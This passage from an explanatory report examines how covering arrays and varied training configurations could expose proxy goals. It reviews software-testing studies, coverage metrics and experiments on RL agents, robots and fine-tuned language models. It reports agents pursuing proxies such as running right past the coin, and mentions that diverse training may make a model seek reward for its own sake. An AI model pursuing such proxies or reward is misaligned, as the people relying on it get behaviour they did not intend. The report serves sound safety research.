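Pairwise suites detected a much higher share of faults in an earlier study of the same company's software. Charbachi, Eklund and Enoiu (2017), in *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing*, planted 1,597 faults of the same six types in 45 programs. Pairwise suites detected 82% of them on average, and suites written by the company's engineers detected 89%. In both studies an engineer from the company supplied the ranges of input values, but the programs and test generators were different. The two pairwise results differ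 by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the difference between strengths 2 and 4 in the later study. In these studies, the strength of the array seems to have mattered less than the choice of programs, values and test generator.

### Would random tests do as well?

Random tests are easier to produce than a covering array, so a covering array is worth building only if it outperforms them. How much it gains depends on how many factors must combine to trigger each fault.

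About 180 tests can cover every pair of values for 20 factors with ten values each, whereas 180 random tests have a 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%, chance of including any particular pair. For ten two-valued factors, a strength-3 covering array with 12 rows always triggers a fault of order 3, while 12 random rows trigger it about 80% of the time.

Most faults involve fewer factors, and random tests rarely miss those. Suppose faults among the ten factors occur in the same proportions as in the browser in the table above, and exactly one combination triggers each fault. The 12 random rows would then find about 92% of the faults on average. The 12-row array would find the 95% that involve at most three factors, plus some of the rest, but no more than 98% in total. The program is idealized, but the calculation shows why the two methods can look almost equally good in practice.

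The difference matters more for proxies than for software faults. A tester who finds 92% of the faults improves the software nearly as much as one who finds 95%. But training can reinforce any rule that earns reward, so a model may learn the wrong rule even if only one proxy survives. A designer therefore has more reason than a tester to want a guarantee that covers every proxy up to a given order.

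Published trials often compare combinatorial tests with manually chosen tests rather than random ones. The 2009 article by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues reports ten projects at six companies, in which two small teams tested the same application at the same time. Teams that used pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as teams that chose tests by hand, and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, a co-author, conducted the study and founded a company that sells a combinatorial testing tool. The trials show that systematic tests can outperform manually chosen ones, but random tests might have done so too.

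### Which measures of coverage predict fault detection?

In the largest recent study, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked whether an incomplete test suite's coverage predicts how many faults it will find. They report 295,624 suites for eight programs, although their breakdown by program adds up to 270,424. Five programs were Unix utilities with planted faults. The other three, BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, had real faults from bug-tracking systems. The researchers built each suite from 2 to 50 tests, either drawing them at random or choosing each new test to be as different as possible from the earlier ones.

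The best predictor of fault detection was t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of t factors that a suite contains. It worked best at t = 3, where it explained 59% of the variation on average. Across the 32 scenarios, results ranged from almost nothing in some for the compression program gzip to about 95% in one for the search program grep.

Qin and colleagues attribute the success of t = 3 to how well coverage at that strength distinguishes one test suite from another. Even a tiny suite contains most single values, and many suites contain nearly all pairs, so coverage at low strengths differs little between suites. At strengths of 4 and above, there are so many combinations that every suite covers only a small share. Strength 3 falls between these extremes for suites of up to 50 tests. The result therefore does not show that the faults involved three factors, or that three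 is the right strength for a covering array.

Some of the correlation may also reflect suite size. A suite of 50 tests will usually cover more combinations and find more faults than a suite of two, regardless of any link between coverage and faults. The correlation is also harder to interpret for the three programs with real faults, because the researchers represented each fault by the combinations of values that trigger it, so a suite that covers more combinations will tend to detect more of these faults.

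Measures that take less computation did nearly as well in some cases. One of these, novelty, is based on how far apart the tests are. It explained 57% of the variation for the spread-out suites but only 39% for the random ones. These results give moderate support to using three-factor coverage to compare partial lists when the budget is too small for a full array, but they don't show how much coverage is enough.

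### Measuring coverage in training data

The same measures apply to any data set whose examples have labels for a fixed list of factors. If Dᵗ is the set of t-factor combinations in a data set D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones, then

t-way coverage of D = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. For machine learning, a comparison between two data sets is often more useful than a comparison with everything possible. Set difference coverage is the share of the combinations in one data set, T, that another data set, S, lacks:

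set difference coverage of T relative to S = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

The value is 0 if S contains every combination found in T, and 1 if it contains none of them. If T is the test data and S is the training data, the measure shows how much of the test is new to the model.

Both percentages can look good even when the training set contains a proxy correlation. Suppose the training set for the two-box task covers every pair of values, except that the star and the red paint are always on the same box. It contains 178 of the 180 possible pairs, so its two-way coverage is 98.9%. A test set with all 180 pairs has a set difference coverage of only 1.1% relative to it. Yet "choose the red box" earns full reward in training and fails whenever one of the two missing pairs appears. A designer should therefore check which combinations are missing rather than rely on either percentage.

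### The rotated digits

The experiment by Cody and colleagues with handwritten digits, part of which the first section described, tested whether missing combinations predict errors. The researchers trained a small image classifier on 9,000 upright digits and then showed it 10,000 rotated images at each of several angles. They described each image by four factors:

- which digit it shows
- whether the digit is 0, 6, 8 or 9, which the researchers treated as containing a closed loop
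- how much ink it contains, in four classes
- which of 25 regions it falls into on a two-dimensional map, which they made with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

They called an image covered if all six of its pairs of factor values had appeared among the upright digits, and uncovered otherwise.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy on covered images | Uncovered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
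|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The classifier did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, but missing pairs account for only a small part of the total decline. Most of the decline came from changes that the four factors did not capture. At 45 degrees, overall accuracy was 44%, compared with 99% for upright digits. If the classifier had done as well on the uncovered images as on the covered ones, overall accuracy would have been 49%, recovering 5 of the 55 percentage points lost.

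The result also depended on the map regions, which the researchers added to have a factor that varies with rotation. The digit and its loop stay the same when an image turns, and the amount of ink hardly changes. Without the map regions, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. They could choose this factor because they already knew that rotation was the difference between the training and test images. Someone who didn't know this might have measured coverage over the other three factors and found nothing wrong.

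Set difference coverage was nearly the same for the two training sets compared in the first section, at 7.8% for the narrow set and 7.0% for the broad one, even though the narrow set left almost six times as many test images uncovered. The measure counts each missing combination once, however many images contain it. On the images its own training set left uncovered, the classifier trained on the broad set did slightly worse than the one trained on the narrow set, at 23% against 30%.

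Fine-tuning on a random sample gave worse results when Cody and colleagues added 50 or 100 uncovered images to it. Accuracy improved when they instead drew the extra images from whole map regions that contained uncovered ones. They suspect that isolated unusual examples distort the boundary between classes, while examples from the surrounding region let it move smoothly. If so, adding a few rows to fill gaps in a table could do harm unless enough ordinary examples accompany them. The experiment used one small classifier from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how much this would matter for larger models.

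### The dispute over coverage and errors

Before this work, several groups had measured coverage inside neural networks, at the level of individual neurons and layers. Cody and colleagues respond to a 2019 criticism of these measures by Li and colleagues, who argued that most of the possible combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Natural inputs occupy only a tiny part of the space, so covering more of it doesn't necessarily make a test more realistic. In initial experiments, Li and colleagues also found no correlation between a test set's coverage inside the network and the number of natural inputs the network got wrong.

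Set difference coverage avoids the first objection because it compares two sets of real data and ignores combinations that appear in neither. Cody and colleagues reply to the second objection that coverage and error correlate in the digit experiment. As the rotation angle increased from 0 to 90 degrees, the share of the upright digits' combinations that were absent from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28%, while accuracy fell. But the experiment tested only seven angles, and the share of the rotated images' combinations that were new to the classifier stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle above zero. The experiment shows that one measure of the data can track errors, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues' finding about neurons, which Cody and colleagues didn't measure.

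Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the test to six public data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each data set and split the test examples by whether the classifier got them right. For each group, they calculated the share of the training combinations missing from it. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

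The size of the groups could produce the same pattern. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it lacks more of the training combinations even if its examples are typical. A more accurate classifier has a smaller group of errors, so the difference between the groups should grow with accuracy, as Cody and Freeman found. Only one classifier showed almost no difference, and it had 48% accuracy on the yeast data, which made its two groups nearly equal in size.

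Their main result came from transforming the features so that examples from different classes lay further apart, and then calculating coverage on the new features. The best of the three transformations they tried increased the difference between the groups in 10 of 18 comparisons, did not change it significantly in five, and reduced it in three, all from the rice data. As with the digits, the choice of factors strongly affected what coverage could detect.

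Testers have since also applied combinatorial methods to language models, as Qin and colleagues mention, and the *Tev* collection from 2026 covers pairs of labels across environments for computer-using agents. Such work can measure how varied a set of tests or environments is, but it does not count how many factors a learned rule uses, and a designer would need that number to choose a covering array's strength.

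### Is a proxy like a fault?

A proxy resembles a fault if we treat each wrong choice as a failure. The proxy's order is then the smallest number of factors whose values are enough to force a wrong choice. This number can be lower than the number of factors that the proxy and the intended rule use together. The next table applies this definition to the two-box task, which has a star and nine cues.

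| Rule that the agent follows | A combination that forces a wrong choice | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the red box | Star on A, red on B | 2 |
| Choose the box that most of three cues point to | Star on A, two of the cues on B | 3 |
| Choose A if the same box is both red and larger, and otherwise choose B | Star on B, red and larger both on A | 3 |
| Choose the starred box, unless the other box is red, larger and nearer | Star on A, all three cues on B | 4 |
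| Choose the box that most of nine cues point to | Star on A, five of the cues on B | 6 |
| Choose B if an odd number of the nine cues are on B, and otherwise choose A | Star on A, one cue on B and eight on A | 10 |

An array whose strength equals the order contains the triggering combination, so it exposes the proxy. Strength 6 is enough for any weighted vote of the nine cues, including the majority vote, although the vote and the star together involve ten factors. The five cues with the most weight always carry more than half of the total, so if all five point to B while the star is on A, the vote is wrong. A strength-6 array would expose the vote that earned full reward in the six-row array, though it would need at least 64 rows. It is a coincidence that six is also the highest order in the software data. A majority vote of 99 equally weighted cues has order 51.

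Weighted votes matter because neural networks compute them easily. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. The results of LaBonte and Muthukumar and of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, both suggest this bias.

These results make it plausible that many proxies have a low order, but they don't measure the order, because a rule that is simple for a network can still involve many factors. A single artificial neuron can compute a vote of 99 cues, yet it can't compute the exclusive-or of two cues it receives as inputs. Software faults may have low orders because people write conditions with few variables. That explanation doesn't carry over to networks, because a neuron can add up hundreds of inputs at once.

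The proxies researchers have demonstrated so far are mostly low-order, such as running to the end of the level instead of to the coin. But in the coin experiment, the researchers chose the cue in advance and built a test that separated it from the goal. A proxy that combined many weak cues could have gone unnoticed in such a test. Bug reports have a similar problem, because they include only the faults that someone came across.

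A more basic difference is that the array itself can change the order of a trained model's failures. A software fault is already in the program when testing begins, and choosing other tests does not change its order. A proxy is a product of the training data. A pairwise array exposes every proxy of order 2, so an agent trained on it cannot learn one perfectly. The failures that remain would therefore tend to have higher orders than those of an agent trained without the array. Even a complete record of the proxies learned in today's environments would not show how many factors the next proxy will involve once designers have covered all the pairs.

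Researchers could measure this on a small scale with the two-box task. They could train many agents on arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4, and on random lists of the same lengths, then test each agent in all 1,024 configurations. For every wrong choice, a short search could find the smallest combination of values that always produces an error. A table like the one for software, with a row for each kind of training set, would then show whether the number of values in these combinations stays low as the array's strength increases or rises to just above that strength.

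## What do reinforcement-learning experiments show about varied environments?

Nobody appears to have trained agents on covering arrays and tested which proxies they still learn, but researchers have varied single factors in small games and robot tasks and measured what the agents learned. In the games, agents trained on 100,000 levels still learned a proxy when the one factor that could separate it from the intended objective stayed fixed. When that factor varied, ordinary training avoided the proxy only if at least about 1% to 10% of levels, depending on the game, separated it from the objective.

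### How many levels does an agent need?

The best-known figures come from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps, so only the number of different levels changed. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on training levels.

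In another trial, agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but their scores with a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

These numbers date from 2019 and may not hold for current agents, since Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalized better. The tests also couldn't show whether agents had learned to separate the reward from a cue that always accompanied it in training, because the new levels came from the same generator and kept the two together. An agent that followed the cue would have earned full reward in both training and testing.

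One row of a covering array can supply many levels, so the level counts in these experiments are not row counts. If an agent needed 10,000 levels and the array had 12 rows, each row would have to supply about 830 of them.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 levels, ten times the largest number that Cobbe and colleagues had found necessary. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to run there, and still did so when the coin was elsewhere.

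Running to the end could mean heading right or heading for the wall, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, "move right" in the part that chooses actions and "reach the wall" in the critic.

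Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. A share of just 2% made agents far more likely to pursue the coin, and larger shares helped further. That 2% was 2,000 of 100,000 levels, and some of those would not have counted against the proxy, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident.

In a *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59% of them, and a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 56%. The agent missed the coin in the other 41% partly because it sometimes died or got stuck. If the levels in the original experiment were similar, then when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent would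 have missed its reward by running right in at most about 0.8% of training levels.

This result covers one proxy in one game, and 2% was the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tried. Still, it shows that a few of the right levels can achieve what many others did not. A covering array would have included such levels in only two rows, one with the coin at the end and one with it elsewhere, provided that the designer had thought to list the coin's position as a factor. The separation guarantee requires only strength 1 here, because the intended rule depends on one factor, the coin's position, and "move right" depends on none.

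Armstrong and colleagues also tested a method that needs no rewards on separating levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training. A person chose between them by looking at sample images. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels. The method still requires levels in which the two hypotheses disagree. It is a proprietary product of the company where two of the five researchers work.

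Moving the goal only slightly was much less effective in a second game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then usually not in the exact corner. One likely reason is that heading for the upper right and then looking around still works well when the region is small. A designer who gives position only two values should therefore place them far apart.

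In the third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

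Varying the numbers of keys and chests would not have prevented this if chests had always outnumbered keys. The designer needs levels that combine many keys with few chests. If each number is a factor with the values "few" and "many", a strength-2 array must include that combination, but a strength-1 array may leave it out.

### Different seeds, different goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

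Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the original game shrank its images before the agent received them, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the preference for gems may therefore have arisen because gems were visible more often. In a simplified maze without this flaw, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the choice was between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others the gem.

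This result comes from how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. Agents could learn to detect the yellow line through either grid, and training gave them no reason to prefer one. An agent that relied on the red grid could not detect a green line properly, so it chose the gem. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly half preferred each. An agent's preference in that test explained 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the choice of grid accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

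The factors a designer varies may therefore not match the features a network uses. For example, if training varied the line's colour between red and yellow, an agent could still find the line using the red grid alone, because both colours appear in it. That agent would fail when the line was blue.

Some behaviours were much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one in 11 kinds of two-object maze. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher needs about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 500. A small sample can miss even common failures. If 45% of runs went wrong, a sample of five would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train so many agents only because each run took about 40 minutes on a graphics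 processor, compared with about 40 hours in the original game.

The seed affected the outcome here because several rules earned full reward. Configurations that distinguish between these rules should make runs more alike by penalizing all but one rule, but the study did not test this.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one of 12 coloured shapes in a maze, some in two stages with a different goal in each. They then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The general preference for colour that the 89% figure seemed to show is therefore not a fixed property of such networks.

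The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and in 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A model that added up a value for each colour and shape also predicted preferences well from the training history alone. It did better than a version with terms for pairs of features, although the two models differed in other ways. In this setting, the learned goals behaved more like weighted votes than like exclusive-or rules, and the previous section showed that a vote of a few cues has a low order.

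Training order also affected what agents valued. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. The old proxy may therefore keep some influence if a designer adds separating configurations only late in training. The effect was modest, since a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well. The study trained each agent with only one seed, so it can't show how much of the difference between any two agents was due to chance.

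### What if separating levels are rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common separating levels have to be. Their theorem about ordinary training, described in the first section, shows that a nearly optimal agent may still follow the proxy if such levels are too rare. It also gives a lower bound on the resulting loss. If separating levels make up a share β of the levels after deployment, and following the proxy on them can reduce reward by more than C, then some nearly optimal agent loses more than βC in reward on average. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the loss is more than 0.45 out of a maximum reward of 1.

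One study tested ordinary training (domain randomization) in three small maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. It drew between 0.001% and 10% of the levels from a generator of separating levels, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Game | Proxy | Seeds | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | 8 | About 10% |
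| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | 3 | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 5 | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on separating ones. Training for much longer helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish. A proxy can persist because its rare failures barely affect the average reward.

Short covering arrays compare well with these thresholds. In the six-row array for the two-box task, every single-cue proxy fails in at least a third of the rows. In a 24-row array of strength 4, the proxy that ignores the star only when the other box is red, larger and nearer may fail in 8% of rows, which is close to the threshold for two of the games. If a proxy fails in only one row of an array with more than 100 rows, its failure rate is below even the lowest threshold. Nobody knows whether the thresholds apply outside these mazes, but they suggest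 that designers should not sample all the rows of a long array equally.

Minimax-regret training, which minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable reward, avoids the problem in theory. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in, so that a single policy can play every level as well as possible. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can see only part of the level.

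In practice, an algorithm has to find the levels with high regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods for doing this. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary distribution, stores those where the agent's regret is highest, and trains on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on separating levels, so these accumulate in the store and appear more often in training than in the ordinary distribution.

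Both methods usually worked at shares of separating levels where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, all the regret-based methods trained agents to pursue the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were separating. When a graph algorithm calculated the best achievable reward exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

Such an exact calculation is rarely possible outside simple games. The practical alternative is to treat the highest reward the agent has earned on a level as the best achievable. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomization. The separating levels in that game have many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward on them by chance. ACCEL then underestimated the achievable reward, calculated a low regret and neglected the levels the agent most needed.

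Prioritized replay also can't select a separating level that the generator never produces, so it didn't help when the share of such levels was zero. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one, for instance by moving the cheese. Regret-based selection therefore doesn't require the designer to identify the proxy, but someone still has to let the relevant factor vary. A covering array ensures that separating levels exist for the listed factors, and regret-based selection can increase how often the agent trains on them.

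### Which combinations should a robot see?

A game generator can produce another level with almost no human effort, but in robotics a person may have to move the table, replace the objects and demonstrate the task again. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines which combinations of factors are worth this effort. The robots in the study learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards. The goal was for them to succeed in new combinations, not to remove a proxy, but both goals involve the same kind of problem, choosing which configurations to train on.

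The main task was to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors had four values each: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the table's texture. This gives 1,024 possible configurations. The researchers compared two ways of choosing 16 of them, with ten demonstrations for each:

- L changes one factor at a time and keeps all the others at their starting values.
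- Stair also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so the configurations move steadily away from the starting point.

In a simulation with two varying factors and ten values per factor, both strategies came close to the results of collecting every combination, with 20 scene changes instead of 100. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat random choice.

The next table shows the results on the real robot. Some of the robots also learned from BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. The new kitchens differed from the training kitchen in lighting and surrounding objects, among other things.

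| Training configurations | Existing data | Success on unseen pairs of values | Success in two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | Yes | Not tested | 31 of 40 |
| L | Yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| Stair | No | Not tested | 0 of 40 |
| L | No | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| One configuration only | Yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

The robots therefore needed both varied configurations and broad earlier data. All the robots in the new-kitchen test had the same number of demonstrations of the task, so the difference between 31 successes and 1 came from how those demonstrations were spread.

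L and Stair are covering arrays of strength 1. The five factors have 160 pairs of values, and each strategy includes only 70. The 90 settings in the test of unseen pairs covered exactly the pairs missing from L. The robot succeeded in 59 of them, so a learner can often cope with a pair it has never seen, but success varied greatly depending on which factors were paired. For fork type and table height, the robot succeeded in eight of nine settings. For fork position and table height, which together determine how the robot has to grasp, it succeeded in only two of nine. A variable-strength array would let a designer fully cover groups of factors like this one and rely on the learner for the rest.

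Sixteen configurations are enough to cover all 160 pairs, because an orthogonal array with 16 rows for five four-valued factors contains each pair exactly once. Gao and colleagues did not test this array, and it would have done worse by their measure, the number of changes to the scene. Any two of its rows differ in four of the five factors, so setting up all 16 takes 65 changes, compared with 20 for Stair. When people have to rearrange a real scene, the number of rows may matter less than how much changes between them.

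### When more variety strengthens a shortcut

Large robot data sets can contain strong proxy correlations because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million episodes. When they asked three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different part of the data. The models appeared to recognize the setting and perform a task associated with it, regardless of the instruction.

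Their theory measures how much the camera viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two equally large parts of a data set share no viewpoints and no tasks, and the two factors are independent within each part, the value is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy of viewpoints and tasks within the two parts, a measure of their variety in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each part, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. Sharing viewpoints or tasks between the parts lowers the upper limit on this value further.

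Simulated experiments broadly matched the theory. A wider range of viewpoints within each part reduced the shortcut in all three kinds of model tested. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave every task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. Although the data had become more varied, the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

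In a trial on a real robot arm, a small amount of data was enough to break such a link. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a model pretrained on large robot data sets, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. They then swapped the viewpoints and gave the robot the same instructions.

| Fine-tuning data | Success rate | Shortcut score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own viewpoint | 0.20 | 0.60 |
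| The same, plus a third task filmed from both viewpoints | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same two tasks, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The third task linked the two parts of the data because it appeared with both viewpoints. Two viewpoints and three tasks make six possible pairs. Training with the third task included four of them, and the test used the other two. Each viewpoint now went with two tasks, so the robot could not choose the right task from the viewpoint alone. The extra demonstrations did not rule out every proxy, because the rule "Do the task that usually goes with this viewpoint, unless the instruction names the third object" still fitted all the training data. Only the missing pairs could have exposed this more complicated rule, and the robot showed no sign of having learned it. As with the fork, the learner did better than the coverage of its data guaranteed,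 though this was a small experiment with one model.

### Do the results extend to language-model agents?

The evidence about learned goals still comes mostly from small games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. Work on language-model agents has mostly examined whether varied environments improve performance. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns when their environments are too similar, and recommends covering different task types, tools and kinds of interaction.

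In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 synthetic programming problems from four kinds of environment. It did better on mathematics tests outside its training than a version trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and it solved more programming problems when both were allowed ten attempts at each. The two training sets also differed in where the problems came from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having four environments.

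*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one domain greatly improved agents' success in that domain but often lowered it in others. The size of the loss depended on the training domain. For one of the starting models, training in a simulated science laboratory or on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban best preserved performance in other domains.

These success rates can't show whether an agent has learned a proxy, because an agent can fail in a new domain either by losing a skill or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Telling the two apart requires tasks where the intended objective and a suspected proxy call for different actions, as they did when the coin was placed randomly. More variety may not help against every proxy, because the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake.

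## What do fine-tuning experiments show about varied data?

In fine-tuning experiments, the share of counterexamples needed to stop a language model from learning a proxy ranged from zero to half the data. The share depends largely on how easily the model can detect the intended feature compared with the proxy, so the 2% that made such a difference in the coin game is not a general rule. Experiments with edited examples also show that counterexamples can make a model worse if they all vary the same feature.

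### Describing a fine-tuning set by factors

Suppose a developer wants a model to recognize good answers to questions, where a good answer is a correct one. Six factors could describe each example:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Topic | Ten subjects |
| Length | Short, medium, long |
| Tone | Formal, friendly, blunt |
| User's stated opinion | Right, wrong, none given |
| Format | Prose, list, table |
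| Correctness | Correct, incorrect |

This gives 1,620 configurations. If nearly all the correct answers in the set are long, "long answers are good" is a proxy. The proxy "answers that agree with the user are good" involves two factors. When the user is right, a correct answer agrees with them, so the set needs examples where the user is wrong.

Developers often use such data to train a reward model, a network whose scores for answers serve as the reward in training a language model. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question, labeled to show which answer people preferred. Each pair resembles the two-box task, since the better answer corresponds to the box with the star, and cues such as greater length can appear in either answer.

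*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Within those pairs, the correlation between cue and choice is 0.31 for lists and 0.09 for jargon. These correlations are much weaker than the perfect ones in the game experiments, but the reward models still relied on such cues more than people did.

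### How many counterexamples does a model need?

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran the standard experiment on this question in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They started with training sets in which the feature that determines the correct label (the target) always appeared together with a spurious cue. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with counterexamples that had the cue but not the target.

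The experiments used minimum description length (MDL) to measure how easily a model can detect a feature. A classifier learns to detect the feature from successive blocks of labelled examples, and the MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. Features the classifier learns quickly have a low MDL. The target's relative extractability is the cue's MDL divided by the target's, so it is above 1 when the target is easier to detect than the cue.

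The first test used a small network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, which is harder to detect and had an MDL about 1,000 times the cue's, the network still made errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

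They then fine-tuned several language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of target and cue. In one, the target was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the cue was that the sentence began with a word such as "often". For each combination, they recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the target was to detect, the lower this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. If the target was easier to detect than the cue, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

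These training sets started with 2,000 examples, so a share of 1% meant about 20 counterexamples. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and a stronger model may find a target such as subject-verb agreement much easier to detect. The percentages are therefore mainly of historical interest. The relation with extractability is more likely to hold for newer models, though Lovering and colleagues did not show that it is causal.

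In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the design with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 had to continue a film review positively if the prompt had the target feature and negatively if it did not. The target that was easiest to detect needed no counterexamples, while three progressively harder ones needed counterexample shares of 1%, 5% and 50%. The researchers discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs in which training had otherwise worked.

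At 50%, the counterexamples broke one proxy correlation but let the model earn reward most of the time with another rule. The target was present in only a quarter of the prompts, so "always write a negative review" was right 75% of the time. The model seems to have learned this rule, because its reward fell sharply on prompts that called for a positive review.

### The missing fourth combination

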